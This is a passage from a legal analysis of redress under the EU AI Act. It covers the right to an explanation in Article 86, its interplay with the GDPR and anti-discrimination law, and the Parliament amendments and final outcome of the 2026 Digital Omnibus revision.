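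The chain would reply that its recruiter made the decision. That defence became weaker in 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A court could well rule the same way on a CV score that a recruiter almost always follows, but the applicant can't be sure it would.

The GDPR also requires "meaningful information" about the logic of automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a person failed an automated credit check for a phone contract, and the company refused to explain the result, partly to protect trade secrets. The court required a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC,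 plausibly argues that the same standard should govern Article 86, which also uses the word "meaningful", but this argument is untested.

BEUC also reads the second exception in Article 86 to mean that the article does not apply wherever the GDPR's right to an explanation does. On that reading, Article 86 matters most when a human played a real part in the decision, because the GDPR right may not apply then. The applicant should cite both laws in the same letter. Otherwise the chain could refuse a GDPR request on the ground that its recruiter took part in the decision, and refuse an AI Act request on the ground that the GDPR applies.

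The applicant can also take a GDPR complaint to the data protection authority, which must report back within three months. If it doesn't, the applicant can sue it. The applicant can also sue the employer and claim compensation. The cuts to the AI Act therefore harm this applicant less than they first appear to. They matter more when the only breach is of the AI Act, for instance when a provider never tested its tool properly.

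Discrimination law addresses the unfairness most directly. Under EU equal treatment rules, a neutral criterion that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it. A penalty for career gaps may well be such a criterion. If the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it.

Those facts are hard to get. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right under these rules to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer. An explanation under Article 86 would help because it might show that the gap lowered the score. But it would cover only one person, and the applicant would probably also need figures on how the tool ranks women and men.

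### Criticism of the remedies

In *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, published by MediaLaws, Simona Demková of Leiden University argues that Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the two that matter, because the deployer must give the explanation but the provider knows how the system works. Her example is an immigration officer who uses ETIAS, the EU's system for screening travellers who don't need a visa. The officer could probably satisfy Article 86 by telling a refused traveller that a search had produced a hit and that someone had checked it by hand, even though neither of them would know whether the hit came from discriminatory profiling.

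This strong criticism also applies to a supermarket that bought its tool from a software firm. It is slightly overstated, because the Act separately requires providers to give deployers instructions that help them interpret a system's output. But those instructions describe the system in general, and an applicant wants to know about one score.

Demková thinks that courts could fix much of this through interpretation. They could require deployers to ask the provider for what they don't know, and public authorities to meet their existing duty to give reasons that people can use in court. That duty would not help someone rejected by a private employer.

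Demková also repeats an older warning from the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that enthusiasm for a right to an explanation could persuade people that no other legal solutions were necessary. That criticism could be made of the final Act, which kept the explanation but dropped the court action that would have given a complaint some force. The Act also relies on affected people to notice that AI was involved, ask about it, judge whether the answer is adequate and find the right regulator. This is often hard for people who have just lost a job opportunity or a benefit.

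The Act's preamble asserts that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights AI systems harm (European Commission, *Recital 170*). For the job applicant this is largely true, at least on paper. Legislators might therefore have seen little need for another set of lawsuits.

The Dutch benefits scandal is a counterexample. The parents could appeal to the courts, but they didn't know why the risk model had selected them. A remedy in another law is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what went wrong, so the better defence of Article 86 is that it makes those remedies easier to use.

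In its paper, BEUC asks for official guidelines requiring an explanation to contain enough information for someone to recognise a possible breach of the AI Act or another law. People would first ask the deployer for an explanation and then, if it pointed to a breach, take it to the market surveillance authority. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short, fixed period whenever they refuse to explain one. If guidelines prove insufficient, it wants the EU to consider changing the law.

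Of these, the fixed period for refusals would help the supermarket's applicant most, since they could otherwise wait months for a reply. The proposal for unprompted explanations is harder to reconcile with Article 86, which gives people a right to obtain an explanation but does not clearly require deployers to give one unasked, and guidelines can't add a duty that the law lacks. BEUC's recommendations also concentrate on deployers, so they leave the problem Demková identifies with the provider mostly unsolved. They would improve complaints but wouldn't oblige the authority to answer them.

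## The 2026 revision of the AI Act and van Sparrentak's amendments

On 19 November 2025, before most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems had begun to apply, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation meant to simplify the Act. The duties for Annex III systems, including the impact assessment, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards on how companies could comply were late.

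### What the Commission proposed

The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start only after it had confirmed that enough standards and guidance were available. They would begin six months after that decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products. If no decision came, they would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. According to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*, Parliament's rapporteurs, Arba Kokalari of the centre-right EPP and Michael McNamara of the liberal Renew group, objected to this structure, which would have left companies unsure when they had to be ready.

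Some systems could stay exempt for much longer than the delay. Under the 2024 Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. The proposal postponed the cut-off for this exemption along with the start date. A supermarket that bought a CV-ranking tool in early 2027 could therefore probably use it for years without any high-risk duties.

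The Commission also proposed to drop a registration duty for providers who decide that their system is not high-risk even though it is on the Annex III list, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or a preparatory task for a human assessment. The 2024 Act required these providers to document their judgement and register the system in an EU database. Under the proposal, they would still have to document the judgement, and national authorities could ask to see the documentation.

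The third relevant change concerned Article 77, which lets equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents drawn up under the Act. The Commission proposed that they request these documents through the market surveillance authority, which would get them from the provider or deployer if necessary. A single point of contact is simpler for companies and could spare a small equality body a long argument with a large supplier, but it makes that body dependent on how quickly another regulator acts. Social democrats proposed a one-month deadline and a guarantee that the bodies could still approach companies directly under other laws. The Left wanted to scrap the change, and the Greens tabled no amendments on Article 77.

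### The registration dispute

Van Sparrentak and Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Pirate MEP, signed the Greens' amendments on behalf of the group. The European Parliament's *Amendementen 171* (2026), a list dated 14 February 2026, includes two of these amendments on registration. Amendment 199 would have deleted the Commission's new wording on systems that providers exempt, and amendment 244 would have kept the matching rule on the database. Neither came with a written justification.

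The duty matters because a provider's decision to exempt a system also removes other people's safeguards. Suppose a software firm sells councils a program that sorts benefit claims into those that look complete and those that need further checks. The firm decides that the program is exempt because it only does preparatory work. The council then does not have to assess the program's impact on fundamental rights, and a claimant whose file is stuck for months has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

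If the firm is right that its program is exempt, little is lost. But if the program scores claimants on their personal circumstances, it is profiling them, and the Act always treats it as high-risk. The council may not notice the mistake, and the claimant almost certainly won't. A public register entry would name the program, describe its purpose and summarise why the firm considers it exempt. A journalist or campaign group could compare the entry with how councils use the program, and complain to the market surveillance authority.

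MEPs from most of the political spectrum tabled the same deletion as the Greens. They included Benifei and other social democrats, McNamara and several fellow liberals, The Left, six German Christian Democrats and two Czech members of the right-wing Patriots group. The German Christian Democrats, who gave the fullest reasons, argued that registration would give authorities comparable data, help them decide what to inspect and alert them to new uses of AI. They said the extra work would be limited because a provider has to assess the system anyway before claiming the exemption.

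The Czech Christian Democrat Tomáš Zdechovský opposed registration and, to reduce bureaucracy, proposed stating explicitly that it was not required. He and four other MEPs also proposed that authorities could request only the minimum they needed to check an exemption, which they said would cut administrative costs without weakening supervision. A firm with a harmless program does gain nothing from registering it, but the defenders of registration had the better argument, because an authority can only request a file on a system it knows about.

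A register would still have been a modest safeguard. It is organised around providers, so a claimant who doesn't know what software the council uses would struggle to find the entry. Systems for policing and migration go into a closed section. Van Sparrentak had also complained in 2023 about the exemption itself, yet the Greens tabled no amendment to it in 2026. Only The Left proposed abolishing it. Voss and Kokalari wanted to widen it, so that a system that profiles people would count as high-risk only if the profiling could materially influence the decision.

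### Could a data protection assessment replace the rights assessment?

The Commission had not proposed any change to Article 27, but four amendments targeted its fourth paragraph. Under the 2024 text, if a data protection impact assessment already meets one of the duties in Article 27, the fundamental rights impact assessment "complements" it. Amendments 223 (Zdechovský), 224 (Lukas Mandl and Sander Smit) and 225 (Voss) would instead have let the data protection assessment replace the rights assessment for those duties. All four MEPs belong to the EPP, and the three amendments have identical texts and justifications, so they probably share a source.

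Their stated reason, which is correct, was that the Act doesn't explain what "complements" means. The data protection assessment is also more demanding in one respect, because the GDPR requires organisations to examine whether their processing is necessary and proportionate, and Article 27 does not.

Read strictly, the amendments would have changed little. They covered only duties that the deployer had already met, and the GDPR does not require a bank to send its assessment to the market surveillance authority, so that duty should have remained. The risk lies in who decides whether a duty has been met. If a bank's data protection assessment covered hackers and careless staff but not whether the model scores recent migrants too low, the bank could still claim that it had already covered the risks to people. This is a realistic worry because national guidance on data protection assessments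 tends to focus on security and confidentiality. The word "complements" makes the bank's claim harder to defend, since it implies that something remains to be added.

Amendment 222, which Mary Khan of the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group proposed without giving reasons, would probably have gone further, although it looked milder because it said only that the data protection assessment "can" be used. A deployer could have relied on that assessment for all of its duties under Article 27 if the two were comparable in scope and content, which is a looser test than "already met".

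Voss, Zdechovský, and Mandl jointly with Smit also asked the Commission for guidelines on Article 27, with standard templates and checklists, because industry found the article hard to comply with. Guidelines would have dealt with the uncertainty about the word "complements" without changing the law. Checklists could speed up the descriptive parts of an assessment, but they are a poor way to judge whether a system treats people fairly.

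### What the Greens proposed and left alone

The Greens accepted some delay. In amendment 409, published in the European Parliament's *Amendementen 318* (2026), van Sparrentak and Gregorová proposed replacing the Commission's conditional timetable with fixed dates. Annex III duties would have started on 2 July 2027, eleven months later than the 2024 Act required but five months before the Commission's latest date. For AI in regulated products, they accepted the Commission's date of 2 August 2028. Other MEPs proposed delays for Annex III ranging from none to two years.

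| Proposed by | Start of Annex III duties |
|---|---|
| Kateřina Konečná; Sandro Gozi and Stéphanie Yon-Courtin | 2 August 2026 (no delay) |
| The Left | 1 December 2026, but 2 August 2026 for the impact assessment where compliance was possible |
| Fabienne Keller | 2 February 2027 |
| Gregorová and van Sparrentak, for Greens/EFA | 2 July 2027 |
| Benifei and other social democrats | 2 August 2027 |
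| Axel Voss | 2 December 2027 |
| Svenja Hahn and other liberals | 2 June 2028 |
| Piotr Müller and Assita Kanko | 2 August 2028 |

The Left's proposal was the most favourable to the impact assessment, and it had a good rationale, since a council can ask whom a system might harm without waiting for an engineering standard. The Greens concentrated on the missing standards. One of their amendments would have required the Commission, in certain circumstances, to adopt substitute specifications by 2 July 2027. The duties would have begun the same day, so a company could have received the specifications with no time to follow them.

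Amendment 371 would have helped affected people more. It would have brought every older high-risk system, including those in private companies, under the Act by the end of 2030. Public authorities would have gained five months beyond the existing deadline, but the supermarket could not have kept its old CV-ranking tool outside the rules indefinitely.

The Greens proposed nothing on the rights to complain and to an explanation. Apparently nobody else did either, because the amendments follow the order of the Act and jump from Article 82 to Article 92. In March 2026, two lawyers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, called weak redress a core failing of the Act that none of the proposals tried to fix (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2026, *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*).

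They also explain why the gap had become more serious since 2024. Legislators had expected a separate AI Liability Directive to help people claim compensation, partly by letting them obtain evidence before deciding whether to sue, but the Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence only once a lawsuit has begun, so people must take the risk of suing before they can see whether they have a case.

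In 2022 van Sparrentak signed amendments that would have let people sue providers and deployers directly. The limited scope of the omnibus may explain why the Greens did not propose this again, since MEPs were supposed to be simplifying a law. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Greens did propose changes to rules on technical standards that the Commission had left alone. They may have judged that a Parliament further to the right than the last one would not strengthen people's rights, and that reopening the articles on those rights could make them worse.

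### The votes and the adopted law

The two lead committees approved Parliament's position on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament passed it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* lists 35 Greens/EFA members in favour, 2 against and 9 abstaining. The Left voted against, by 31 to 8.

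Van Sparrentak's individual vote on the omnibus is unconfirmed, as is any public explanation of their position. The Greens had one clear reason to support the deal, since it banned AI tools that produce fake nude images of people and van Sparrentak and Gregorová had tabled such a ban. But voting for the deal also meant supporting a delay to the duties for Annex III systems, which would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026.

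The new dates are those in Voss's amendment, which he took from a Council text of January 2026. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, an announcement of the deal, gives 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products. The impact assessment therefore applies from 2 December 2027, which differs by five months from the date the Greens preferred.

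The revision left the wording of Articles 85 and 86 unchanged, as the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026 in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* confirms. They belong to a chapter that the Commission had not proposed to delay, so they very probably took effect on 2 August 2026. People can already use the right to complain, for instance about a banned practice. The right to an explanation is harder to use, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. A job applicant who asks a supermarket for an explanation before December 2027 will probably have to rely on the GDPR.

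Registration very probably survived too, in a weaker form. According to Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, the compromise texts of March 2026 kept it but let providers of exempted systems leave out key information. If the missing information includes the reasons for the exemption, outsiders will find it much harder to spot an unjustified exemption. The final wording on registration is unconfirmed, as are the outcomes for Article 27(4), Article 77 and older systems.

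The negotiators did add to the Act's list of finable breaches a company's failure to share the information and assistance that a provider of a high-risk system needs. Voss had asked for something similar, warning that duties without a sanction could become "paper obligations". The list still omits the impact assessment and the right to an explanation. The Greens' only amendment on fines opposed the Commission's plan to extend the lower maximums for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large for that category. The final text grants small mid-caps the lower maximums, except when they break the Act's bans.
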